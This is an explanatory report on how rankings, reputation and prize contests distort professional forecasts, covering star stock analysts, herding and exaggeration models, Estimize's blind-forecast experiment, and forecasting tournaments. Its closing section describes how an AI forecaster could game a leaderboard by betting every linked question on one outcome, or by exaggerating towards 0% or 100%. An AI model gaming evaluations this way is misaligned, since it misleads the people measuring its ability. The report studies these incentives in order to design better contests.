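The job market gives analysts a reason to be accurate but also a reason to be too optimistic. *Analyzing the Analysts: Career Concerns and Biased Earnings Forecasts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that accurate forecasters were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage house. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better job prospects. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when the analyst's employer had helped sell shares in the company the analyst covered, and also during the stock market mania that ended around 2000.

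The likely reason is that optimism brings in business. Any client can act on a buy recommendation, but usually only those who already own the stock can easily act on a sell recommendation. A brokerage that earns commissions on trades therefore gains more from buy recommendations.

When clients vote on rankings, analysts may also win votes by making their public advice worse. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2022) studied a Chinese star-analyst competition and looked for cases in which an analyst publicly recommended buying a stock while a fund manager connected to the analyst sold it. Fund managers were more likely to vote for analysts with whom this happened often. Hirshleifer and colleagues infer that the analysts privately told these clients to sell. The evidence is indirect because nobody recorded the private advice.

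### What changes when an analyst wins a title

Jung and colleagues measured the effect of becoming a star by comparing analysts who finished third, and so won the title, with those who finished fourth. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Comparing stars with all other analysts wouldn't isolate the title's effect, because stars were different to begin with. But if a small and unpredictable difference in votes separates two analysts, their later behavior should differ only because one of them won.

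The study used *Institutional Investor*'s voting data for 2001 to 2014, covering 849 contests. Third-place analysts scored 11.8 on average and fourth-place analysts 9.9, and half the gaps between them were below 1.3. Analysts didn't know their scores before publication, so they couldn't make a last effort to move from fourth place to third. In the year before the vote, the two groups' forecasts did not differ detectably in optimism, accuracy, boldness or frequency.

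The table shows how much higher or lower the third-place analysts were after the vote. The middle column covers only pairs with close scores, which are a fairer comparison.

| Measure | Pairs with close scores | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast minus actual earnings per share | +$0.17 | +$0.09 |
| Size of the error, in either direction | +$0.11 | −$0.01 |
| Boldness, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +24 | +22 |
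| Forecasts per company per year | +1.4 | −1.2 |

Optimism and boldness rose in both columns. Boldness means how far an analyst is from the consensus, compared with other analysts covering the same company. An analyst with good private information should sometimes be far from the consensus, so boldness isn't the same as exaggeration. UNSW BusinessThink's *How reputation affects the quality of analysts' earnings forecasts* describes research finding that more reputable analysts rely less on companies' own earnings guidance, and that could also lead them away from the consensus.

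The evidence that winners became less accurate is much weaker. It disappears when all pairs are included, and even among the close pairs, most versions of the test are statistically significant only at the 10% level. The average also depends heavily on a few very large errors. In the year before the vote, the average error was more than 50 cents in both groups, but the median was 12 cents.

*Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Management Science*, also omits accuracy and boldness from its abstract. The abstract still reports that winners become more optimistic, move prices more, get priority on earnings calls and have better careers. It concludes that winning makes finance professionals "more, rather than less, strategic". The omitted results may still hold, but the optimism finding is clearly safer to rely on.

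The 2019 draft calls the winners "newly-ranked", but the extra optimism seems to come from analysts who had held the title before. Among the close pairs, finishing third added about 25 cents of optimism for analysts who had been stars in the previous three years. For the others, the estimated effect was close to zero. The difference is only marginally significant, but it gives little support to the idea that winning a first title makes analysts overconfident.

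Winning also gives an analyst more influence over prices. Jung and colleagues found that stock prices reacted more strongly to forecast revisions by third-place analysts than to those by fourth-place analysts. In *The Shine of Star*, Chen and Lu found that an award can move prices even without a new forecast. Right after the ceremony, investors reacted positively to stocks the winners had already recommended and negatively to those recommended by finalists who narrowly lost. A star who wants to generate trading therefore has more power to do so.

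Voters may also become more forgiving of analysts who have won the title. The investment writer Klement, in *Stars are treated differently*, summarizes a newer paper by Aharoni and colleagues, which finds that voters punish ordinary analysts for forecasts that go badly wrong but tend to overlook the same mistakes by stars. A star can then gain from a bold forecast that succeeds without losing as much from one that fails.

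### What changes when a star has a rival

Aharoni and colleagues found that star analysts' forecast errors were 20–25% smaller when another star covered the same company. They used the first forecast that each star made for a large company each year from 2002 to 2015, 18,157 forecasts in all, and divided each error by the company's actual earnings.

Companies covered by several star analysts are usually larger and easier to predict. But the gap in accuracy remained when the study compared the same analysts and companies over time, and when it looked only at companies that switched between one star and several. The presence of another star made stars more accurate, but having more analysts in general did not.

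The most persuasive test uses analysts who lose the title. Suppose two stars cover a company in 2010, and the ranking published that October drops one of them. Voters judged his work in the spring, so any decline in its quality had probably happened by then. The remaining star still believes she has a rival when she makes her 2010 forecast, but she knows he is gone from the ranking by the time she makes her 2011 forecast.

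When the number of star analysts covering a company fell from several to one, the stars' average error rose by 0.10, or about a third. The rise was 0.12 relative to similar companies whose number of stars hadn't changed. It was still large when the demoted analyst kept covering the company, so the loss of his research doesn't fully explain it. The error in the consensus forecast of all analysts also rose, by 0.09 relative to similar companies.

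The result is uncertain partly because the first year's average error includes the analyst who was about to lose the title, while the second year's doesn't. Aharoni and colleagues reply that demoted stars were probably less accurate, so leaving them out should have lowered the average. But that is harder to assume, because voters put accuracy near the bottom of their list. When a company lost a star but still had at least two, forecast errors fell relative to those for similar companies, and the paper doesn't explain why.

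A bigger question is whether rivalry makes stars work harder overall or only shifts their effort between companies. A star covers about twelve companies and shares roughly 60% of them with another star. If she spends more time on the shared companies and neglects the rest, her forecasts will be better for the shared ones, but part of the gap will come from worse forecasts for the others. Aharoni and colleagues describe stars as concentrating their effort on shared companies. Without a period in which nobody published a ranking, we can't tell how much accuracy the contest adds in total.

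Star analysts have a reason to try to be more accurate than each other. In the study, a star earned a win by being the most accurate star covering a company. Stars with five wins in a year were more than twice as likely as those with none to move up the next ranking or keep first place. Voters may reward accuracy more than they say they do, or the most accurate stars may also be better at things voters value more than accuracy.

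### What analysts do when they fall behind

Yin and Zhang used quarterly earnings forecasts from 1991 to 2007 to test whether analysts who are doing badly halfway through the year take more risks, since they won't catch up by agreeing with everyone else. They called a forecast bold if it was above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both. They ranked analysts by their accuracy in the first half of the year and checked whether the low-ranked analysts' forecasts became bolder in the second half.

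The top-ranked analyst in an industry had 17% lower odds of becoming bolder than the bottom-ranked one. Among colleagues at the same brokerage house, who compete for bonuses, the odds were 27% lower. The effect was stronger later in the year and in years when winners earned especially large rewards. It was also stronger among inexperienced analysts, even though they usually stay closer to the consensus than experienced ones.

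Bold forecasts tend to be more accurate than forecasts near the consensus, because analysts usually make them when they know something. Yin and Zhang also found that an increase in boldness was a weaker sign of good information among analysts who had fallen behind, which suggests that these analysts exaggerated some of their forecasts to improve their rank.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret. Yin and Zhang gave large companies more weight when they ranked analysts, reasoning that voters and employers care more about those companies. An analyst who covers small companies could therefore rank low despite making accurate forecasts. Yin and Zhang also estimated the mid-year ranks themselves, and an analyst might have judged her own rank differently.

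### Can rivalry help if winning does harm?

Aharoni and colleagues found that stars forecast better when another star covers the same company, while Jung and colleagues' 2019 draft found that winning a title makes analysts less accurate. Both can be true. Suppose a star has an average error of 0.20 on the 60% of her companies that another star also covers and 0.25 on the other 40%, for an overall average of 0.22. An analyst who narrowly missed the title and has an error of 0.21 on every company is more accurate overall, even though the star's errors are 20% smaller where she has a rival.

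Stars' forecasts got worse after their rivals dropped out, which fits the idea that analysts work hard to win a title and relax once they have it. But third-place stars have more reason to keep working hard, since more than 40% of them lose the title within a year, compared with about 12% of first-place stars. If the fear of losing a title kept analysts disciplined, third-place stars should be especially careful.

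Comparing third and fourth place also can't show which group changed. The winners may have become more optimistic, or the analysts who narrowly missed may have become more cautious and worked harder. They had good reason to try, since 37% of them reached the top three the following year.

A simpler explanation is that analysts do whatever earns them votes, pay and promotion. Accuracy plays a small part in earning these, and optimism often helps. Accuracy may matter more when two star analysts cover the same company, because clients can compare their forecasts directly. On this view, the ranking can encourage the same analyst toward accuracy in some situations and salesmanship in others.

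These studies can't separate the effect of publicity from that of the rewards that come with it, because star analysts also get higher pay and better access to companies. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) separated rank from money in laboratory experiments, by comparing rankings that carried no prize with tournaments that paid for rank. According to Jung and colleagues' summary, finance professionals took more investment risk when they learned they were behind, and adding money made little further difference. Students did not respond to the rankings in this way.

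## Does a public reputation push forecasts towards the consensus?

Stock analysts who won a star title moved further from the consensus, but a public reputation could also push forecasters towards it. The economist Dean Croushore suggested in 1997 that some participants in forecasting surveys shift their forecasts towards the consensus to avoid bad publicity if they are wrong, while others make unusually bold forecasts to stand out. Ottaviani and Sørensen quote this remark in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006) and analyze the incentives behind each behavior.

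A forecaster herds only if her report is closer to the consensus than her own best estimate is. A forecast near the consensus can also be sincere, because a forecaster who knows little beyond what everyone knows should make roughly the same forecast as everyone else.

### How shading makes a forecaster look better informed

Suppose the public expects the economy to grow by 2% next year. A forecaster has also done private research that, taken by itself, points to 4%. How far she should move from 2% depends on how reliable each number is. Ottaviani and Sørensen measure reliability by precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. If μ is the public expectation, s is her private signal, and ν and τ are their precisions, her best estimate is

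f = (τs + νμ) / (τ + ν).

With equal precisions this is 3%, halfway between the two numbers. If her clients paid her for a small error, she would report it.

Now suppose her career depends on whether clients think her research is good. Neither she nor they know yet whether it is. The clients know the public expectation, see her forecast and later see how much the economy grew. If they believe she reports honestly, they can work backwards from a forecast of 3% to a private signal of 4%. They then compare that signal with actual growth. The closer the two are, the better they think her research is.

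But she expects growth of 3%, so she expects a signal of 4% to look one point too high. She would prefer clients to think her research had pointed to 3%, so she reports 2.5%, which is what an honest forecaster with a signal of 3% would report.

The table shows the trade-off when both precisions equal 1, with errors in squared percentage points.

| Her report | Signal that clients infer | Expected squared error of her forecast | Expected squared error of the inferred signal |
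|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2.5% | 3% | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Shading makes her forecast less accurate and her research look more accurate.

The incentive depends on clients using the forecast to infer what the forecaster knew. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that honest reporting is again her best strategy if clients commit in advance to judging her by the size of her error. A published proper scoring rule is such a commitment, as long as readers rely on the score rather than their own impressions. The model therefore fits a pundit or a bank economist better than an AI system whose developers care only about its average Brier score.

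It also matters that the forecaster doesn't know how good she is. Good forecasters have more private information, so their honest forecasts differ more from the public expectation. A forecaster who knows she is good may therefore exaggerate to prove it.

### Why the audience ends up with vague forecasts

Shading to 2.5% works only while clients take forecasts at face value. Once they realize that a forecaster with a 4% signal reports 2.5%, they will infer the 4%. To make them think her signal is 3%, she now has to report 2.25%, as a shading forecaster with a 3% signal would. When clients realize this too, she has to shade further. As long as they can work out her exact signal from her forecast, she wants to report a different number, so exact forecasts can't remain informative.

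A forecaster can be honest if she makes a less precise statement. Suppose she says only whether growth will be above or below the public expectation of 2%. If her signal is 4%, she thinks growth will probably exceed 2%, so she has no reason to say "below". Clients who hear "above" can't tell whether her signal was 2.1% or 4%. In the example, their best estimate of growth is 2.56% after "above" and 1.44% after "below".

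These estimates are right on average, so there is no lasting bias towards the consensus, but clients still lose information. Their expected squared error is 0.68, compared with 0.50 if the forecaster had given them an honest number and 1 if they had ignored her. Ottaviani and Sørensen also describe a worse but equally stable outcome in which the forecaster says the same thing whatever she has found, so nobody learns anything from her.

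If the model is right, the damage from reputation would be hard to detect by looking for bias, because the forecasts would be correct on average but contain little information. An example is a pundit's "growth may surprise on the upside".

### How a contest pulls the other way

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's second model, many forecasters compete and the one closest to the outcome wins. The model represents this as a prize shared by everyone who is exactly right. All forecasters give some weight to the public expectation of 2% growth, so many will be right if growth turns out to be 2%, and few if it turns out to be 4%.

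The forecaster is most likely to be exactly right at her honest forecast of 3%. Moving a little higher barely lowers that chance but noticeably reduces the number of people she would share with. If everyone else is honest, her best report is her own signal of 4%, with no weight on the public expectation. If everyone reasons this way, the forecasts spread out and there is less to gain from moving. The forecasts settle where someone with a signal of 4% reports 3.24%.

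This exaggeration persists even when everyone understands it, because the prize depends on the forecast itself, not on what people infer from it. A well-informed audience can correct for the exaggeration and recover each forecaster's signal, but it can't remove the incentive to exaggerate.

Real forecasters often face both pressures. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine the two by multiplying the payoffs from reputation and from the contest, each raised to a power that reflects its weight. The weights add up to 1. Applied to the same example, their formula gives these forecasts:

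| Weight on reputation | Forecast with a signal of 4% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24% |
| 0.20 | 3.00% |
| 0.33 | 2.73% |
| 0.50 or more | No exact forecast is credible |

The weights depend on the units and precisions in the example, but the pattern is general. A bias towards the consensus can now last, because the contest gives the forecaster a direct reason not to move too far towards it. At one mix of reputation and contest incentives, the two distortions cancel and she reports honestly. Abolishing the prize for the best forecaster could then bias her forecasts towards the consensus, because the prize had been offsetting her concern for reputation.

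### Do professional forecasters herd?

Honest forecasts vary less than outcomes because forecasters can't foresee every boom and recession, so the tight clustering that people often take as evidence of herding can occur without it. A better test is whether a forecast's position relative to the consensus predicts its error, which it shouldn't if forecasters are honest. If forecasts above the consensus usually turn out too high, forecasters are exaggerating their disagreement with it. If they usually turn out too low, forecasters are herding.

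Marinovic and colleagues estimated their model on 1,318 forecasts of annual US economic growth that *Business Week* published from 1972 to 2004. Forecasters gave their private signals a weight of about 0.27, while honest forecasters with equally noisy signals would have given them 0.13. The forecasters therefore exaggerated their differences from the consensus rather than herding towards it, and the estimated weight on reputation was close to zero.

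The estimate is less certain than it would be if all the forecasts were independent, as the calculation assumes. They cover only 33 outcomes, and one unexpected recession makes everybody wrong in the same direction. The estimate also can't show that competition caused the pattern, because forecasters may have sincerely overrated their own research, which would have the same effect.

Studies of company earnings forecasts have also tended to find exaggeration, according to Ottaviani and Sørensen. The economists Michael Keane and David Runkle argued, however, that errors shared by many analysts made such results look more certain than they were. Marinovic and colleagues cite some evidence of herding in analysts' recommendations, since stock prices react more strongly to recommendations further from the consensus. If analysts shade towards the consensus, those who still depart from it probably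 have strong reasons, so investors would be right to react more.

The pressure to conform is easier to see among junior analysts. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts, and also for bold forecasts, even after adjusting for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, revised more often and published later, which would have let them see other analysts' forecasts first.

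The reputation model can explain why bold analysts are punished even when their forecasts are just as accurate. Suppose two analysts cover different companies, and the public expects each company's earnings to grow by 2%. One analyst forecasts 2%, the other forecasts 3%, and both are exactly right. If the public expectation and each analyst's private signal are equally precise, an audience that assumes honesty will treat each forecast as the average of the two, and so infer private signals of 2% and 4%. The first analyst's signal then looks exactly right, while the second's looks a percentage point too high. There are simpler explanations, such as employers finding a junior's bold mistakes more embarrassing, but in either case juniors have a reason to stay close to the consensus.

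*Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) nevertheless found that bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience, worked for a large brokerage or followed fewer industries. Herding revisions were also more closely related than bold ones to the errors that remained, which suggests that analysts who herded had relevant information and didn't fully use it.

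Bold forecasts can be more accurate than herding ones and still be exaggerated. In the growth example, the contest forecast of 3.24% has an expected squared error of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for an honest forecast and 1.50 for repeating the public expectation of 2%. The finding that bold forecasts beat herding ones therefore doesn't settle whether bold analysts exaggerate.

### A laboratory test of the reputation model

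Field data don't show what a forecaster privately believed, so *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) used a game in which the experimenters controlled everyone's information. The main sessions had 94 participants, each either a reporter or an evaluator.

In each round, a computer drew a ball from one of two equally likely urns. Every ball had a shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. In the informative urn, the shell always matched the core, while in the uninformative urn the two colors were unrelated. The reporter saw the shell and reported a color. The evaluator saw the report and the core, then estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher, so they were paid for seeming well informed.

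Most cores were blue, so blue represented the consensus. Reporters who saw an orange shell could honestly report orange or report blue instead. Those who saw a blue shell had to report blue. The experimenters varied how strongly the odds favored blue.

| | 60% of cores are blue | 80% of cores are blue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an orange shell has an orange core | 67% | 43% |
| Expected rating for reporting orange, if the evaluator trusts reports | 44% | 29% |
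| Expected rating for reporting blue, if the evaluator trusts reports | 22% | 38% |
| Reporters choosing to be honest, with human evaluators | 49% | 37% |
| Reporters choosing to be honest, with trusting computer evaluators | 66% | 34% |

The first three rows follow from the contents of the urns, and the last two show the choices of reporters who already had some experience of the game. As the model predicts, reporters were less honest when the public expectation was stronger. In that case, an orange shell was more likely to be misleading than right, so reporting it honestly would usually have made the reporter look uninformed.

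But reporters misreported about half the time even when only 60% of the cores were blue and honesty could have earned them more. Given how the human evaluators behaved, honesty was only slightly more profitable than misreporting. When Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with computers programmed to treat every report as true, about two thirds of choices were honest. Reporters also varied, with about 41% misreporting most of the time under both sets of odds and 30% staying mostly honest under both, even when honesty cost them money.

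Evaluators didn't fully account for how often reporters disguised orange shells as blue. When 80% of cores were blue, evaluators gave an average rating of 30% after a blue report that turned out wrong, but the rating should have been about 44%. By punishing these wrong reports too harshly, they made herding less attractive. Meloso and colleagues suggest that clients might get more honest advice if they could easily see how accurate an expert's past statements were.

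The experiment didn't test this argument for publishing track records. Every reporter faced an evaluator who saw both the report and the outcome, so there was no comparison group without a reputation to protect. The experiment also involved only one reporter at a time, so nobody could gain by standing out from rivals.

### Named and anonymous economists

Comparing named and anonymous forecasters comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity. *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) found that economic forecasters in the *Business Week* survey, which wasn't anonymous, made more radical forecasts as they grew older and more established. These forecasts were generally less accurate, so the forecasters' accuracy worsened over their careers.

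Lamont took this as evidence that reputation influences forecasts. A young, unproven economist might stay near the consensus, as junior analysts do, while an established one might have less to lose by standing out or be more confident in her ability. But people's views and methods also change with age, and a forecaster who has become famous for one theory may sincerely believe in it.

If reputation causes the pattern, the pattern should weaken when forecasts are anonymous. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes individual forecasts under code numbers, so researchers can follow each forecaster over time without knowing their identity. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, used the survey to check an earlier version of Lamont's paper and got results that contradicted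 it.

Stark pointed to a methodological difference between the surveys and argued that a more general theory of forecasting could account for both results, so they may not show that publicity makes experienced forecasters more radical. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite his paper as confirming that forecasters face similar incentives in anonymous surveys, which is hard to reconcile with his own summary.

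The surveys also differ in other ways. *Business Week* collected its forecasts once a year, while the Philadelphia survey is quarterly. They have different panels, and the Philadelphia survey typically keeps forecasters whose long-run accuracy is satisfactory. Its participants therefore still have a reputation with the organizers, even if the public doesn't know their names.

Anonymity may also affect forecasts less than it seems to. Marinovic and colleagues cite industry experts who say that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have already prepared for publication. Preparing a second set takes effort, and a forecaster might worry that the organizers would notice the difference. If most participants reuse their public forecasts, something other than anonymity must explain why Stark's results differ from Lamont's.

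Marinovic and colleagues also found that forecasts were more spread out in the anonymous survey than in the *Business Week* one. Croushore, writing about the Philadelphia survey in 1993, expected anonymity to let economists take extreme positions without feeling pressure to conform, and the wider spread fits that. But he also noted that anonymous forecasters get no credit for good forecasts and no blame for bad ones, which some economists thought would make them less accurate. The wider spread could also come from forecasters taking less care.

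Marinovic and colleagues propose analyzing the economists who take part in both surveys, which would remove many of the differences between the panels. That comparison would still miss any effect of publicity on economists who give both surveys the same forecast. A randomized test would be cleaner, as long as forecasters knew from the start whether they would be named.

### Hiding other people's forecasts

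Forecasters can move towards the consensus because they learn from it, even if they aren't worried about their reputation. Da and Huang (2019) studied this in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, using Estimize, a website where professionals, students and others forecast companies' earnings. Users could build a public record of their accuracy, and the site rewarded the top scorers with recognition and prizes. Before forecasting, they could open a page that showed the site's current consensus and everyone's individual forecasts.

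Da and Huang could see which users had opened that page from 2012 to 2015. Users who forecast 10 cents above the consensus were too high by about 4 cents on average if they hadn't opened it, and by about 1.5 cents if they had. Looking at the page made individual forecasts more accurate, but the average forecast was less accurate when more users had looked. But users chose whether to look, and those with little information of their own may have looked more often.

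Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen visitors until they had made their own. These visitors could still see the average of Wall Street analysts' forecasts for the company. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by a user who could see everything.

Users who could see other forecasts were individually more accurate, by about 0.2 cents. But when Da and Huang averaged the forecasts for each company, the average from users who could not see other forecasts was closer to actual earnings in 62 of 103 cases. They report a p-value below 0.0001, while a simple sign test gives about 0.02. The result is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is much weaker than they suggest.

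Better individual forecasts can produce a worse average. Suppose a company will earn $1.10 a share. Working separately, one user forecasts $0.94 and another $1.22. Their errors are 16 and 12 cents, but one forecast is too low and the other too high, so the average of $1.08 is only 2 cents off. If the second user sees the first forecast and lowers hers to $1.02, her error falls to 8 cents, but the average drops to $0.98, which is 12 cents off.

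Da and Huang describe this with an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared gap between each forecast and the group's average. In the example, working separately gives 200 − 196 = 4 square cents. Seeing the first forecast gives 160 − 16 = 144. The individual errors shrink, but the diversity that would have canceled them out shrinks more.

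The second user did nothing dishonest. Someone who learns that another informed person disagrees with her should usually change her mind. Da and Huang call this herding, but Estimize users who had seen the consensus still gave their own views too much weight on average, which is closer to what this report calls exaggeration. Similarly, an AI system that stays near a market price may be giving its best estimate, even if that estimate adds little information to the price.

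Averaging honest forecasts can give a poor estimate, as Marinovic and colleagues explain, because each forecast already includes the public expectation. Suppose nine forecasters have independent signals that average 4%, each as precise as the public expectation of 2%. Each forecaster gives half the weight to the public expectation, so their honest forecasts average 3%. Someone who saw all nine signals would count the public expectation only once and estimate 3.8%. If all nine forecasters exaggerated as in the contest, their average would be 3.24%, which is closer to 3.8%. Exaggeration can therefore improve the average even though it makes individual forecasts less accurate.

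In a pilot with 13 companies, Da and Huang compared the same users' forecasts before and after they saw other people's. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for ten companies, the average of the revised forecasts was more accurate for two, and one was a tie. Da and Huang call such findings compelling, but most of the differences were a fraction of a cent. The ten gains from blind forecasting add up to about 3.2 cents, and so do the two losses, with nearly all of the losses coming from the drug company Gilead. Hiding other people's forecasts therefore made no difference to the average size of the error.

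Users' reputations also affected what other people forecast. Da and Huang measured influence partly by how often other users viewed someone's forecasts. Influential users weren't more accurate than others. Yet people who had seen influential users' forecasts gave less weight to their own information, and the consensus tended to move towards those forecasts. This part of the study wasn't randomized, so some of the movement may reflect news that everyone was reacting to. Still, a ranking based on popularity might spread the mistakes of the top-ranked users.

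In November 2015, Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts from everyone until they had submitted their own. Before the experiment, its consensus was more accurate than the Wall Street consensus 56.7% of the time. After the change, the figure for the same companies was 64.1%. The gain was smaller for companies with more than 30 forecasts, from 62.4% to 66.7%, and could be due to chance. Comparing Estimize with Wall Street helps account for periods when earnings were easier to predict, but not for other changes on the site, such as the arrival of better forecasters.

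## What goes wrong when only the top ranks are rewarded?

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest, forecasters of economic growth exaggerate only moderately, reporting 3.24% when their honest forecast is 3%. On public leaderboards for AI systems, forecasters mostly give probabilities for yes-or-no events. A prize for first place can then lead them to report numbers much further from what they believe, even if the organizer ranks them by a proper scoring rule.

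### When honesty loses the contest

Witkowski and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example of two forecasters predicting one event. One believes the event has an 80% chance, the other 90%, and the better Brier score wins the prize. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance, and her expected Brier score worsens only from 0.16 to about 0.18.

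The second forecaster can reason the same way and report 97%, and the first can respond with 98%. Neither has a reason to stop before 100%. If both report 100% and the organizer breaks the tie with a coin toss, each wins half the time, while a forecaster who reports a lower number than the other wins only if the event doesn't happen. Readers then see two forecasts of 100% from people who believed the chances were 80% and 90%.

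Sometimes the best forecaster can't win by being honest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses, even though her expected Brier score is 0.25 and theirs is 0.41 (lower is better). To get an even chance of winning, she has to report more than 90% or less than 10%.

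In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analyzed forecasters who care both about their score and about beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%, which makes well-calibrated people look overconfident. A reader who knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it, but only if different beliefs still lead to different reports. If one forecaster believes 80% and another believes 90%, but both report 100%, the reader can't recover those beliefs from the reports.

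A contest can also make the leader too cautious. The mathematics department at the University of York runs prediction tournaments for football championships. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes how he won the first one in 2010. He was ahead with a few games left, so he replaced his own probabilities with more cautious ones to protect his lead. These were almost the same as the bookmakers' probabilities, which the colleague in second place had been submitting all along.

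Players who are behind have the opposite incentive, as Yin and Zhang's stock analysts did. After the department switched to logarithmic scores, some players near the end of the tournament staked everything on one result and finished with a score of minus infinity. MacKay's solution is to collect all forecasts before the first match, so that players can't react to the standings. They can still exaggerate from the start, like the two forecasters above.

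### A winner who forecast his rivals

The machine-learning competition site Kaggle holds a yearly contest to forecast the American college basketball championship. For every possible pairing of the 68 teams, contestants submit the probability that one team will beat the other. In 2017 the statistician Andrew Landgraf beat more than 440 competitors by forecasting both the games and the other contestants' entries.

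*wisdom of week 20* (2017), a blog post that reproduces part of Landgraf's interview with Kaggle, describes his method. He first modeled each team's chance of winning each game, then used entries from 2015 to model what his competitors were likely to submit. He simulated the championship and the competing entries 10,000 times. Contestants could enter twice, so he drew many pairs of entries from the range that was plausible under his basketball model. He submitted the pair that put him in the top five, the places that won prizes, in the most simulations.

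Landgraf estimated that his honest best guess would have had a 15% chance of winning a prize, compared with 25% for the optimized pair of entries. Some of that gain may have come from having a second entry. Both figures depend on his models, although the score he expected to need for fifth place was about right. His employer, Battelle, describes his approach in *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, saying that luck plays a big role in such contests and that the goal is to "maximize that luck".

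Landgraf broke no rules, and his entry may still have been a good forecast. But his approach is a problem for organizers who want accurate probabilities. Witkowski and colleagues point out that contestants who work this way try to win rather than to be accurate, and spend time studying each other that they could have spent studying the games.

### Bets on linked questions

Gambling is more likely to win the top rank when many questions depend on the same event. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system in September 2024 forecasting political and economic events in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest system would estimate each probability under a Republican and a Democratic win, then average the two,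 weighted by each party's chance of winning. To top the leaderboard, a system should instead pick a winner and answer every question as if that party had already won.

Suppose the answers to 20 questions all depend on a single event that has a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster who honestly says 50% on every question is certain to score 0.25. One who answers as if one outcome were certain has an equal chance of scoring a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1. Her average score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but against a field of honest forecasters she comes first half the time.

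This gamble is attractive because the questions are linked. If the 20 questions were independent coin tosses, a forecaster who answered each with 0% or 100% would need at least 16 correct answers to beat 0.25, and her chance of that would be about 0.6%.

Paleka and colleagues also give a milder example. A hidden coin toss decides whether a series of other coins will land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. The table shows each forecaster's expected logarithmic loss per toss (lower is better).

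| Forecast of heads on every toss | Loss if the coins favor heads | Loss if the coins favor tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 33% | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The honest forecast of 50% has the best average. But over a long series it almost always loses to one of the other two.

This can distort a ranking even if nobody gambles on purpose. If a leaderboard compares many AI systems with different leanings, the ones that happened to lean towards the eventual election winner will rise to the top. Paleka and colleagues therefore expect leaderboards to overestimate the top system's ability. They were unsure whether language models in 2025 actually bet this way, because the models' answers to related questions weren't very consistent with each other.

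Paleka and colleagues quote the human winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". He estimated his chances by dividing the probability that his predictions were right by the number of competitors with similar ones. Forecasters in Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest face the same trade-off, and they move away from the crowd to avoid sharing the prize.

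Adding more questions from the same year may not help much, since an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects nearly all of them. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several periods, each with its own starting date, so that the result of any one election is unknown in only one of them. If there were three periods and each depended on a single 50-50 event, the gambler would have to win all three bets to beat 0.25, and her chance of success would fall from one in two to one in eight.

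### How much of a rank is luck?

Even if everyone is honest, a small difference in scores may mean nothing. MacKay shows how to estimate the role of luck when two forecasters answer the same questions. If they report q and r, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the difference between their squared gaps is

(q − x)² − (r − x)² = (q − r)(q + r − 2x).

The outcome shifts this difference by 2(q − r), so when two forecasters disagree more, luck also has more effect on their ranking. If p is the true probability, the standard deviation of the difference is 2|q − r|√(p(1 − p)), which is at most |q − r|. Over N independent questions, the standard deviation of the average difference is therefore at most δ/√N, where δ is the root mean square of their disagreements.

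Suppose two forecasters typically disagree by 15 percentage points, and the difference between their Brier scores on each question has its maximum standard deviation of 0.15. An observed gap of 0.01 in their average scores is then statistically significant at the 5% level only if they answer at least about 860 questions, since 1.96 × 0.15/√860 is about 0.01. With 860 questions, a test would detect a true gap of 0.01 only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,760 questions.

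A gap of 0.01 is worth detecting because a forecaster loses that much by being 10 percentage points off on every question. But linked questions carry less information than independent ones. In the extreme case where questions come in groups of 20, with each group depending on a single event, the number of questions needed to detect the gap rises from 860 to about 17,000.

MacKay won the 2010 tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, but he estimates that he would have needed a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster. He concludes that he probably got lucky. The players' ranks were reliable only to within about three to five places either way.

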